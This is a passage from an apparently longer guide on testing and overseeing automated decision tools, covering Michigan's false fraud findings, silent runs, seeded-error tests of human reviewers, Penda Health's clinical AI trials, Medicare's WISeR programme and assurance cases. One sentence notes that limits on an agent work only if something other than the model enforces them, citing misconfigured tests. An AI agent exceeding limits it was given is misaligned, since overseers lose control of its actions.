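A reversal means the agency could not support its finding of fraud. In most of these cases, it still thought the claimant had been overpaid, but not on purpose. In one batch, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. It reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer could supply weekly figures. Investigators may have halved the error rate shown in the table, or they may have received different cases. In court, the agency gave a very different estimate of the share of cases the computer decided alone, saying it may have been only 14.8%.

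Appeals corrected at most about a tenth of these mistakes, even assuming every appeal succeeded. Only 4,955 cases ended in an appeal, while the review reversed about 44,000 findings that nobody had appealed. The 30% in the invented chain therefore looks optimistic.

The agency announced $20.8 million in refunds in August 2017, almost four years after the launch. Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman had protested on time in December 2014 against a bill for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It cancelled the finding that September and returned his money. He and others sued for damages, and the state argued first that they had sued too late and then that the constitution gave them no right to damages. The Michigan Supreme Court did not reject the second argument until July 2022, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

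The state agreed that October to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people share the money, or about $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency blames computer errors for about 40,000 false accusations, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), but the settlement covers only people who lost money without a chance to defend themselves. An earlier ruling on deadlines had also excluded some of the other people accused.

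In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, however, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found two senior officials immune from a lawsuit by Cahoo, Mendyk and two other claimants. The agency had sent all four questionnaires and notices with a right of appeal, and took their money or refused them new benefits only months or years later. No earlier case had clearly made this unlawful. The court did not decide whether the notices were good enough, and an institution that plans for failure should in any case do more than is needed to protect its officials from liability.

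### The response plan

A plan for the hypothetical benefits office could start with triggers, which are numerical thresholds at which the office would pause the tool or part of the process.

| What the office watches | Normal | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims flagged | 7% | 10% | Staff contact nobody until they have checked the payroll file |
| Wrong flags among the 100 that staff check each week | 73 | 85 | The office pauses the tool |
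| Letters that come back undelivered | 3% | 6% | All deadlines stop |
| Decisions that appeal judges uphold | 80% | 60% | The office pauses the tool and reviews past decisions |

A trigger that is too sensitive causes false alarms, and staff learn to ignore it. If a system raises 100 flags a week and 73% are normally wrong, at least 80 will be wrong by chance about once every 14 weeks, and at least 85 about once in five or six years. The office should set triggers before launch, because afterwards people find reasons to wait. When suspected fraud rose fivefold in Michigan, someone should have checked a few files by hand.

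The plan should name a person who can stop the system without calling a meeting, and a deputy to cover holidays. Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected overpayments in Michigan, testified that she had no power to stop collection. When people phoned her unit to ask whether they owed the money, staff told them to hang up and call another number. In the benefits office, anyone who answers the phone should be able to put a single claim on hold, and the head of claims should be able to stop the tool, even where no law requires the office to suspend it.

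The switch has to stop everything that follows from a decision. Michigan switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 but was still taking Mendyk's money in July 2016. The benefits office should therefore list the letters, deductions and debt transfers that a flag triggers, and test that the switch stops them all.

When the tool is off, staff have to do the work by hand or leave it undone. An office can usually leave overpayment checks undone for a week or two, since it just keeps paying people. If the tool approves new claims, the office must be able to process urgent ones without it, because applicants need the money. That takes enough staff who still know how, and an agency that cuts a third of its jobs because of a new system may not have them. If each of Michigan's 62,784 reviews had taken an hour, the whole review would have kept about 35 people busy for a year. Benefits staff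 should process some claims by hand every month and occasionally practise a full shutdown.

To repair the damage, the office has to know whom it harmed. For every decision, it should keep the data the tool used, the version of the rules, the letters it sent and a log of who did what. In Mendyk's case, a court could see from the log that a batch process had made the change, whatever the witness believed. If a bad payroll file arrives, the office should keep a copy before replacing it. Otherwise, the office can't tell which flags came from the bad file.

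A notice to a claimant should say which weeks and wages are in question, where the figures come from, that software selected the claim, and what happens if the claimant doesn't reply. The office should never treat silence as an admission. When it discovers a fault, it should write to everyone whose case the fault affected, including those who never complained, and try another way of reaching people whose letters come back.

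Appeals should go to someone who can look at the evidence afresh and overrule the tool, and the office shouldn't collect any money until the appeal is over. The time limit for appealing should start when the claimant learns of the decision. Since so few people appeal, the office should also recheck a random sample of unchallenged decisions. If it finds errors with a common cause, it should correct all the affected cases without waiting for appeals.

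The office should repay people automatically, with interest and any bank charges or late fees that the mistake caused. It can set aside money for this before launch, using the same arithmetic as in the error chain. If it expects 800 wrong decisions that cost people £500 each, it needs £400,000. A manager who has to budget for this may also watch the error rate more closely.

Finally, staff need an easy way to report incidents, including near misses such as a doubled file that someone noticed in time. A report should record what happened, how many people it affected, how the office found out and what it changed in response. The office should also send the report to the tool's provider, which can warn any other offices that use the same product.

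### Failures that nobody listed

Finding possible failures and planning for them is easier for a tool with one job. A general-purpose language model can read a payslip, draft a letter or write code, and no team could list everything that might go wrong. Khlaaf argues that such models have too many possible uses for anyone to assess their risks in general.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, draw on Charles Perrow's 1984 normal accident theory. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly affects the others, and that operators can't understand these accidents as they happen. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI to cause more such accidents because it makes systems harder to understand. They also describe organisations that avoid accidents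 for long periods through training, redundancy and a strong safety culture, although practice tends to drift from written procedure when nothing goes wrong for a while.

An institution can limit the damage even from a failure it hasn't thought of by restricting what a system may do and how fast, and by making sure staff can undo the result. Khlaaf proposes a version of the first limit. She wants assessors to examine AI within an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work.

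Suppose the benefits office lets an agent update at most 50 claims a day, and each change takes effect two working days later. If an unforeseen fault makes every change wrong and staff notice at the end of the third day, the agent will have made 150 bad changes, and staff can still cancel about 100 of them. Without the limits, it could have changed all 10,000 claims overnight. The limits reduce the damage whether the cause is a bad file, a new model version or a malicious letter, so the office doesn't need to predict which it will be.

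Speed limits could have helped in Michigan too. The agency made about 3,000 fraud findings a month. If it had allowed only 300 a month until judges had ruled on the first appeals, it could have accused a tenth as many people before learning that the findings didn't hold up.

But a limit on speed mainly gives people time to notice a problem. If the agent gets one change in 50 wrong, and the mistakes look plausible, it will harm about 250 people in a year without exceeding its daily limit. So the office still needs to check random cases. Limits also have a drawback, since a two-day delay is harmless for a change of address but not for an emergency payment. And they work only if something other than the model enforces them, as Anthropic learned from its misconfigured tests.

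Some harm can't be undone, however quickly the office responds. It can refund a deduction, but it can't give back a home that a family has lost or recall a medical record emailed to a stranger. When a task could cause this kind of harm, a member of staff should take the final step. For example, the agent can prepare an email, and a member of staff should check the address and send it.

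## Trying the system with staff on live cases, in stages

Staff who check every email an agent drafts will still miss some wrong addresses. The benefits office can't learn how many from tests on old cases, because those tests leave out the staff. It has to try the system on live cases, and it can limit the harm by doing so in stages.

| Stage | Question | The office moves on when |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Does the tool work as well on today's cases as it did on old ones? | It meets the pass marks again and its data arrive on time |
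| Supervised pilot | Can staff use it and catch its mistakes? | Staff catch enough planted errors without falling behind |
| Controlled comparison | Are people better off than under usual practice? | Results are better, or as good for less money, and no group is clearly worse off |
| Wider release | Does it work in other offices, with ordinary staff? | Each new office gets results close to those of the comparison |
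| Continued monitoring | Does it still work? | Never, because the checks last as long as the tool does |

The office should fill in the last column with its own numbers before the trial starts, just as it sets pass marks before a test. It can shorten the process for a tool that does little harm when it's wrong. A model that sorts complaints might need only a short silent run and a pilot, but a tool that can cost someone their rent money should go through all five stages.

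### Silent runs

In a silent run, the tool processes live cases, but the staff deciding those cases don't see its outputs. The outputs therefore can't hurt anyone or influence the decisions that testers later use to score the tool.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is the cause of a baby's swollen kidney. Its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance, when the team ran it silently on new patients. These patients differed in age and in the mix of left and right kidneys, and the format of the scans had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

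The number of true cases determines how long a silent run should last. If the benefits office gets 400 claims a week and 2% are overpaid, it sees eight overpayments a week and needs about three months to collect 100. As in local validation, officers also have to check some claims the tool didn't flag.

Researchers have no standard way of running these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI after the development stage, mapped the studies instead of combining their results, because their designs and terms varied so much. A buyer who hears that a product "passed a silent trial" should therefore ask how long the trial ran, who could see the outputs, and how the testers established the right answers.

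A silent run can measure more than accuracy. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* also advises teams to compare results between groups of patients and to try difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal, before moving on. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring something closely related to the result that matters. For the benefits office, that could be the number of overpayments the tool flagged before any officer noticed them.

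The office also has to decide what to do if the hidden output points to an emergency that staff seem to have missed. Ignoring it could be indefensible, but telling staff spoils the test. A hospital could have one doctor outside the ward look at the most serious alerts, step in when a patient is in danger, and record each case so that the analysts can account for it.

A silent run can't show how staff will react to the outputs. Staff might ignore correct alerts, or accept wrong ones they would never have come up with themselves.

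### Testing the people who check

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues measured its effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave them six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from GPT-4o. They left the advice unchanged for one group and inserted errors into it on three cases for the other.

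The doctors scored 84.9% on average with the normal advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's answers, so training alone is not enough. But the experiment was small, and no group worked without advice, so some of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from believing bad advice.

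In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that allow governments to use an algorithm as long as a person oversees it. This depends on people being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong. Green argues that the evidence is against this, because people often defer to bad outputs and override good ones. He says the oversight requirement then makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before relying on it.

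Some reviewers do help. In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff removed 12% of the travel matches by looking people up in the payroll system, which gave them a separate source of information. Green's argument is strongest when reviewers see only a flag and a score and have nothing to compare them with, but his remedy makes sense for both kinds of review.

An institution can get the evidence from a seeded-error test, in which it plants known mistakes among the outputs staff review. Suppose the large agency from the earlier error chain plants 50 and its reviewers catch 30. Their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. The agency's tool makes 2,000 wrong decisions a year, so about 550 to 1,080 of them would get past review. A director who considers 1,000 too many can't rule that out yet, and would need to plant more errors to narrow the range.

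The test has to resemble normal work. If half of the outputs are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious, so the agency should plant errors at about the usual rate. At a rate of 2%, planting 50 errors takes 2,500 cases. The errors should be of the kinds that the tool makes, including plausible ones. Reviewers should know that the agency runs such tests but not which cases contain planted errors, and someone has to remove every planted error before it affects a claimant. The agency should also spread the 50 errors across many reviewers so that the result doesn't reflect only one person's performance.

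The test should count both the errors reviewers miss and the correct decisions they wrongly overturn. The agency makes 98,000 correct decisions a year. If its reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they fix 1,200 decisions, but if they also overturn 5% of the correct ones, they spoil 4,900. At that catch rate, review would do more harm than good whenever reviewers overturned more than about 1.2% of correct decisions.

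### Enough time to check

A reviewer who receives 100 flags in a seven-hour day has about four minutes for each. If reading the payslips takes 15 minutes per flag, she can check only 28 properly and will have to rush or leave the rest. The agency should therefore run the seeded-error test at the workload it expects after launch, because reviewers who catch the errors at ten flags a day may miss them at 100.

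Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cuts had left the department without the resources for it. He wants AI agents to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, good risk management and continuous monitoring of the department's networks. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

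Rojas is at least open about the staffing. A department that promised human review and gave each reviewer four minutes would be in much the same position without admitting it. But his conditions mostly concern security. Minimal privileges can stop an agent from accessing systems it doesn't need, but they won't stop it from wrongly refusing a claim it has permission to decide. An agency without enough reviewers can use the tool for fewer decisions, let it approve claims but not refuse them, or raise the threshold so that it flags fewer people. If none of these is acceptable, the agency has too few reviewers to use the tool at all.

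### Penda Health's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit and look for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced it.

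In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no harmful advice, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The second version ran automatically. It showed a green tick if all was well, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge for serious ones.

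Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. Testing showed that this was too late, because by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Testers also found that acknowledging one red alert could set off another. Neither problem would have shown up in a test of GPT-4o's medical knowledge.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the others, so Penda also knew which alerts they would have seen. The study covers 39,849 visits according to its abstract, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These error rates, calculated from the published results, are for March and April.

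| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are large improvements. But the doctors judged only the written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. Two doctors who rated the same visit also disagreed quite often about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

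The tool made little difference at first. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left a serious one unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as those who couldn't see them. Penda's staff watched clinicians and found that the advice was arriving too slowly, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the thresholds, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians, and told each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed around 40% among those who couldn't. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards.

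Penda made these changes at around the same time, so nobody can say which worked. Ranking clinicians by how many alerts they leave unresolved also rewards them for agreeing with the tool even when it is wrong. A seeded-error test would show whether they had come to defer to it too much.

Fewer errors on paper did not clearly improve patients' health. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

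*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which measured patients' results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

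Those raw figures slightly favour doing without the tool, but the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. In one clinic, 329 patients were in the group with the tool and only 24 in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. For every 1,000 patients, using the tool might therefore result in anywhere from 13 fewer failures to one more.

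Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group, and more to allow for differences between clinicians. The trial also started only four days after the first study ended, so some of its control group may already have learned from the tool, which would make the benefit look smaller.

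Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The experts considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. In these clinics, ignoring good advice was apparently a bigger problem than accepting bad advice, though 42 bad alerts are too few to show how well clinicians would spot them.

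It seems reasonable for Penda to keep the tool and continue measuring its effects. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Across Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, that would mean 2,000 fewer failures, for about $16,000 in model fees at four cents a patient. At the pessimistic end of the estimate, there would be 400 more failures a year. The researchers found no sign that the tool had harmed anyone, but they couldn't have detected rare harms. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits the tool with helping her find a baby's suspected heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, but the trial was too small to measure how often that happens.

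### Medicare's WISeR programme

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are over 65 or disabled, began a very different trial in January 2026. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It requires prior authorisation (advance approval from the insurer) for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain. Traditional Medicare had rarely required this.

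CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). A doctor sends a request to a private technology company, whose software may approve it, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review the request before the company refuses it. The doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A doctor who treats the patient without asking first faces a review before Medicare pays.

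The companies earn a share of the savings from requests that don't lead to a paid claim. They get nothing extra for approving a request, and CMS takes back their share if a doctor appeals and wins. Poor quality scores also reduce a company's pay, but only by 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records.

A 10% penalty may be too small to matter. Suppose a fifth of the refusals that a company gets paid for are wrong. Approving those requests would have cut its earnings by 20%, so it is better off refusing them even after the penalty. The penalty works only if wrong refusals are already rare. CMS can also withhold all payments or expel a company, which is a much stronger deterrent if companies expect CMS to do it.

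CMS had reasons to expect savings without much harm. Under an earlier programme, Medicare's half-yearly spending on five outpatient procedures fell by almost a third between late 2019 and late 2023, to $35 million. Evaluators of another programme, for regular ambulance rides, found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. Avoiding needless surgery can also spare patients injury. But Medicare reimburses its usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, rather than paying them a share of the spending they refuse.

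Patients and doctors soon complained. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, made two five-hour round trips for a spinal injection that had previously required one trip, and that his clinic then asked him to come back to fill in a form. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, was refused an injection three times and was outraged to learn that AI had been involved. Doctors had expected answers within 72 hours, but some patients waited four weeks or more.

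CMS was finding problems too. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Innovaccer's website for requests in Ohio was still not working a month after it should have opened. CMS also questioned the pattern of refusals at Virtix Health, in Washington, which EFF says refused more requests than it approved in the first three months.

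Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the problems were technical and had not affected clinical decisions. On the main complaint, Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports that CMS maintains licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. That may not contradict Magnuson, since a clinician may simply have signed what the software recommended. CMS could check for this with a seeded-error test, by planting requests that meet Medicare's rules but that the software recommends refusing.

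In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. So about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first were later approved. The review evidently changed outcomes, although some of those requests may only have lacked a document. Medicare's private plans approve 92% of requests nationally, but a lower rate is to be expected under WISeR because it covers procedures that CMS chose for suspected overuse.

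CMS plans an independent evaluation and may track later surgery, painkiller prescriptions and emergency visits. Evaluators should be able to estimate how much spending fell, and perhaps whether patients' health suffered, by comparing the six states with others. It will be much harder to tell whether AI helped, because prior authorisation and AI arrived together and no state used ordinary staff without the software. Each state also has a different company, so it will be hard to tell whether poor results are due to the company or the state.

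Another weakness of the savings figure is that it counts a request a doctor gives up on the same way as one for a useless procedure. CMS could have learned more by randomly assigning the clinics in each state to the old rules, prior authorisation by staff, or prior authorisation with AI. A month of testing with invented requests would probably have exposed the missing letters and the broken website before any patient had to wait.

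### When a pilot is a deployment

A pilot is a test rather than a deployment if its result could change what the institution does next. Whether it affects real patients doesn't settle the matter, since Penda's trials and WISeR both did. The institution has to decide in advance what result would make it stop, collect the evidence to recognise that result, and be able to go back to the old way of working. The pilot should also be no bigger or longer than it needs to be to answer its question.

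By this standard, Penda's second trial was a test, because it had a main outcome, a comparison group and a planned number of patients. Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot was a flawed test because the city had nothing to compare the model with on the same applications, though the city did stop the pilot. The Robodebt pilots hardly count as tests, since the department expanded the scheme without properly evaluating them.

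WISeR is mostly a deployment with an evaluation attached. It applies to everyone in traditional Medicare who needs one of the procedures in six states, and it is due to run for six years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR substantially affects the rights and obligations of patients and providers, so CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. CMS needed only a few weeks and a few clinics to discover that a company wasn't sending letters, although rare harms, and perhaps savings, take years and many patients to measure.

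Calling a system's launch a pilot matters because people tolerate more problems in a pilot, and US federal policy exempts some pilots from its usual checks. To find out whether a launch is really a pilot, an official can ask what result would end it. If nobody has an answer, she should apply every check that a full launch would need.

### Wider release and monitoring

The benefits office can keep learning about the tool while extending it to more branches. If it has ten branches, it can introduce the tool in one more each month, in random order, and compare the branches that have it with those still waiting. The gradual rollout also limits the damage if the pilot's staff were unusually good, as HMRC's were.

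Monitoring often stops after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of medical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for doctors to oversee the system once it was in use. Some of the hospitals may have had one and not written about it. Still, a tool's users are often the first to notice that something has changed, so they need someone to tell.

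The office should keep measuring the staff as well as the tool. It can repeat a small test with planted errors every few months, since reviewers who have seen many correct outputs may stop looking closely. It can also track how often staff disagree with the tool. A sudden fall in disagreement could mean that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking, and the planted errors would help the office tell which.

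The office would also benefit from keeping a comparison group, such as a random 5% of claims handled in the old way, provided that the old way is safe. Suppose the old way leaves 4% of claims wrongly paid and the tool halves that. Out of 10,000 claims a year, the office should find about 20 errors among the 500 it handles in the old way and 190 among the other 9,500. If the gap between the two error rates closes, the tool is no longer helping, even if its accuracy score hasn't changed.

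When the supplier releases a new model, the office can run it silently beside the old one before switching. Penda's results are for GPT-4o, and a 2026 model would probably give better advice. But it might take ten seconds to respond instead of three, and Penda's clinicians gave little attention to alerts that came too late.

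## Assembling the evidence and deciding whether to launch

An institution may have several hundred pages of results after it has tested a tool, put it before an ethics panel, planned for its failures and tried it out with staff. A senior official then has perhaps an hour to decide whether to launch. An assurance case arranges the results into an argument, so the official can see what the decision depends on and where it might be wrong.

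Engineers have long used such arguments under the name "safety case". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. A regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the system best, has to argue that it has met the goal. This approach suits technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

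### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case has one top claim, for example that a tool is acceptable for a stated job in a stated place. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe an argument in which each step supports a claim with either smaller claims or evidence such as test results.

The top claim has to specify the use and the setting. Nobody can test whether "the triage tool is safe", because the tool may be safe only when a nurse is watching.

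A case also lists its assumptions, the things it relies on without proving. HMRC's child benefit pilot relied on experienced staff checking payroll records before any payment stopped. If somebody had written that down as an assumption, the workshop participants who moved the check would have had an obvious reason to ask whether the pilot's results still applied.

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine. Suppose a tool found 94% of urgent patients in last year's records. Nurses may already have typed "urgent" in the notes that the tool reads, or the hospital may since have opened a stroke unit and so receive different patients. Either would make the 94% a poor guide to how the tool will perform now. The team writes down each defeater and either answers it with evidence or marks it as open.

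### A case for a triage tool

A hypothetical emergency department sees 40,000 adult walk-in patients a year, about 4,000 of whom urgently need a doctor. A nurse now identifies them at the door. The hospital wants a tool that reads each patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes and suggests who is urgent, but the nurse would still decide. The case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
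| Top claim | Version 3.1 is acceptable for suggesting to a triage nurse which adult walk-in patients at this hospital are urgent |
| Domain correctness | It finds at least 90% of urgent patients. In 4,000 past visits it found 376 of 400, or 94% (95% confidence interval 91% to 96%) |
| Ethics review | The use is justified and fair. A panel that included former patients approved it, provided that anyone told to wait can ask a second nurse to look again |
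| Failure mitigation | Staff catch most mistakes and can work without the tool. Nurses caught 40 of 60 planted errors, and in a drill they switched to paper in four minutes |
| Assumption | Nurses measure vital signs before they open the tool |
| Open defeater | The tool may miss more urgent patients among those who need an interpreter, because nurses write shorter notes about them. It found nine of 12 |

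Nine of 12 is 75%, but with so few patients the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. The tool might work well for this group, or it might miss about half of these patients.

To see how much that matters, the hospital needs to know how often it misses urgent patients now. Suppose a review of old files shows that nurses working alone miss 5% of urgent patients overall and 12% of those who need an interpreter. These are the expected numbers for a year.

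| | Urgent patients | Missed by nurses alone | Missed by nurses with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter needed | 3,880 | 186 | 70 |
| Interpreter needed | 120 | 14 | 4 to 21 |

In the top row, the tool misses about 210 patients and the nurses catch two-thirds of them. If the tool's sensitivity and the nurses' catch rate were both at the pessimistic ends of their ranges, the tool and nurses together would miss 145 patients, which is fewer than are missed now. In the bottom row, the tool might make things better or worse. The true number could even exceed 21, because a nurse who has had only a short, difficult conversation with a patient has little information for correcting the tool. This doubt weakens both the domain correctness and failure mitigation sub-claims.

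### Refuse, narrow or launch with conditions

Refusing the tool here would wrongly leave about 116 additional urgent patients a year in the waiting room. Refusal would be right if the department couldn't reliably tell who needs an interpreter, or if half of its patients needed one.

The hospital could instead narrow the top claim to patients who don't need an interpreter. The tool would then show no suggestion when the nurse ticks the interpreter box. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a limit written only in technical documents may have little effect on what staff do, so the screen should enforce it. A fair objection is that the patients the department serves worst would see no improvement. The panel should hear that objection, and the hospital should probably hire more interpreters whatever it decides about the tool.

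A third option is to launch for everyone on the condition that a second nurse sees each patient who needs an interpreter and whom the tool would leave waiting, about three patients a day. The condition would last until the hospital had results for 100 urgent patients from this group, which would take ten months and narrow the uncertainty to about eight points either way. Someone needs to be responsible for reporting the results by a set deadline, and the tool should switch off for these patients if nobody reports by then.

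The conditional launch is better if a second nurse is always available. If the night shift often has only one nurse, the narrower use is safer, and the hospital can still run the tool silently on the excluded patients to collect the missing evidence.

The hospital can also rely less on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands how a trained model works well enough to rule out faults, so they would surround it with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly. For example, a fixed rule could mark every patient with a blood oxygen level below 90% as urgent, whatever the model suggests. The rule is easy to test, but it would miss a heart attack patient whose oxygen level is normal.

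Mukundan and colleagues propose similar decisions in their Validity Case, a written justification for each claim an institution relies on when it makes decisions about people. If a claim has no clear meaning, the institution should reformulate or withdraw it. If the claim is clear but there isn't enough evidence for it, as with the interpreter patients, the institution should gather more, narrow the use or wait. Evidence that supports a limited use justifies only that use. If evidence later contradicts the claim, the institution should suspend the system and reconsider past decisions, which Centrelink was slow to do.

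Someone has to judge whether the case justifies launching the system. Under the definition Kapusta and colleagues use, a system is "assured" only when the relevant people have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the argument for it. For the triage tool, the person who signs should be a named official who did not write the case and whose career won't suffer if she says no.

### Five frameworks

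An institution can take the structure of its case from AMLAS, a method for machine learning published by a group at the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. At each stage, the team fills in a template argument with its own evidence. For a tool that looks for cancer in X-rays, a safety requirement might become a minimum share of cancers found and a maximum share of false alarms, both set with reference to what human experts achieve. The team must show that verification was independent of the model's development. It must also keep a log of the mistakes it expects, so that the rest of the system can handle them.

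AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that somebody has already set the right safety requirements for the whole system. Setting those requirements can be the hardest part. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, where doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what an unsafe treatment would be. A prostate cancer tool could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a new hazard that emerged only during deployment. AMLAS is also meant mainly for models trained on labelled examples, not for language models.

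York researchers have also written a template for the ethical side, *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). The argument starts from the claim that a use is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy. It rests on four principles from medical ethics (justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respect for people's autonomy), supported by transparency. The team making the argument lists the benefits, risks and restrictions for each group of people. It must then remove any arrangement in which a group bears only risk, gets very little benefit and no compensation, or loses too much control over its own affairs. The people involved then negotiate over what is left.

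If the hospital launched the triage tool for everyone without conditions, patients who need an interpreter would bear a new risk with no demonstrated benefit. Under this template, the hospital would have to address that problem before launching. But people could easily disagree about what "reasonably" means, and Porter and colleagues work through only one example, an imaginary robo-taxi service.

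The framework by Kim and colleagues is for outside assessors. The assessors start with a responsibility matrix, a table of who should do what, from executives to the people the system affects. They interview these people, collect data, code and documents, and fill in a maturity matrix. In it, they grade around 40 topics on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for what it produced.

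Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. At a large company, they interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. One employee said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At a public agency, they interviewed seven people about a tool for allocating housing assistance, and one of its users had found no way to learn how the tool affected the people it was meant to help. Both findings are useful, and an assessor could have made the first before the company spent money building the tool.

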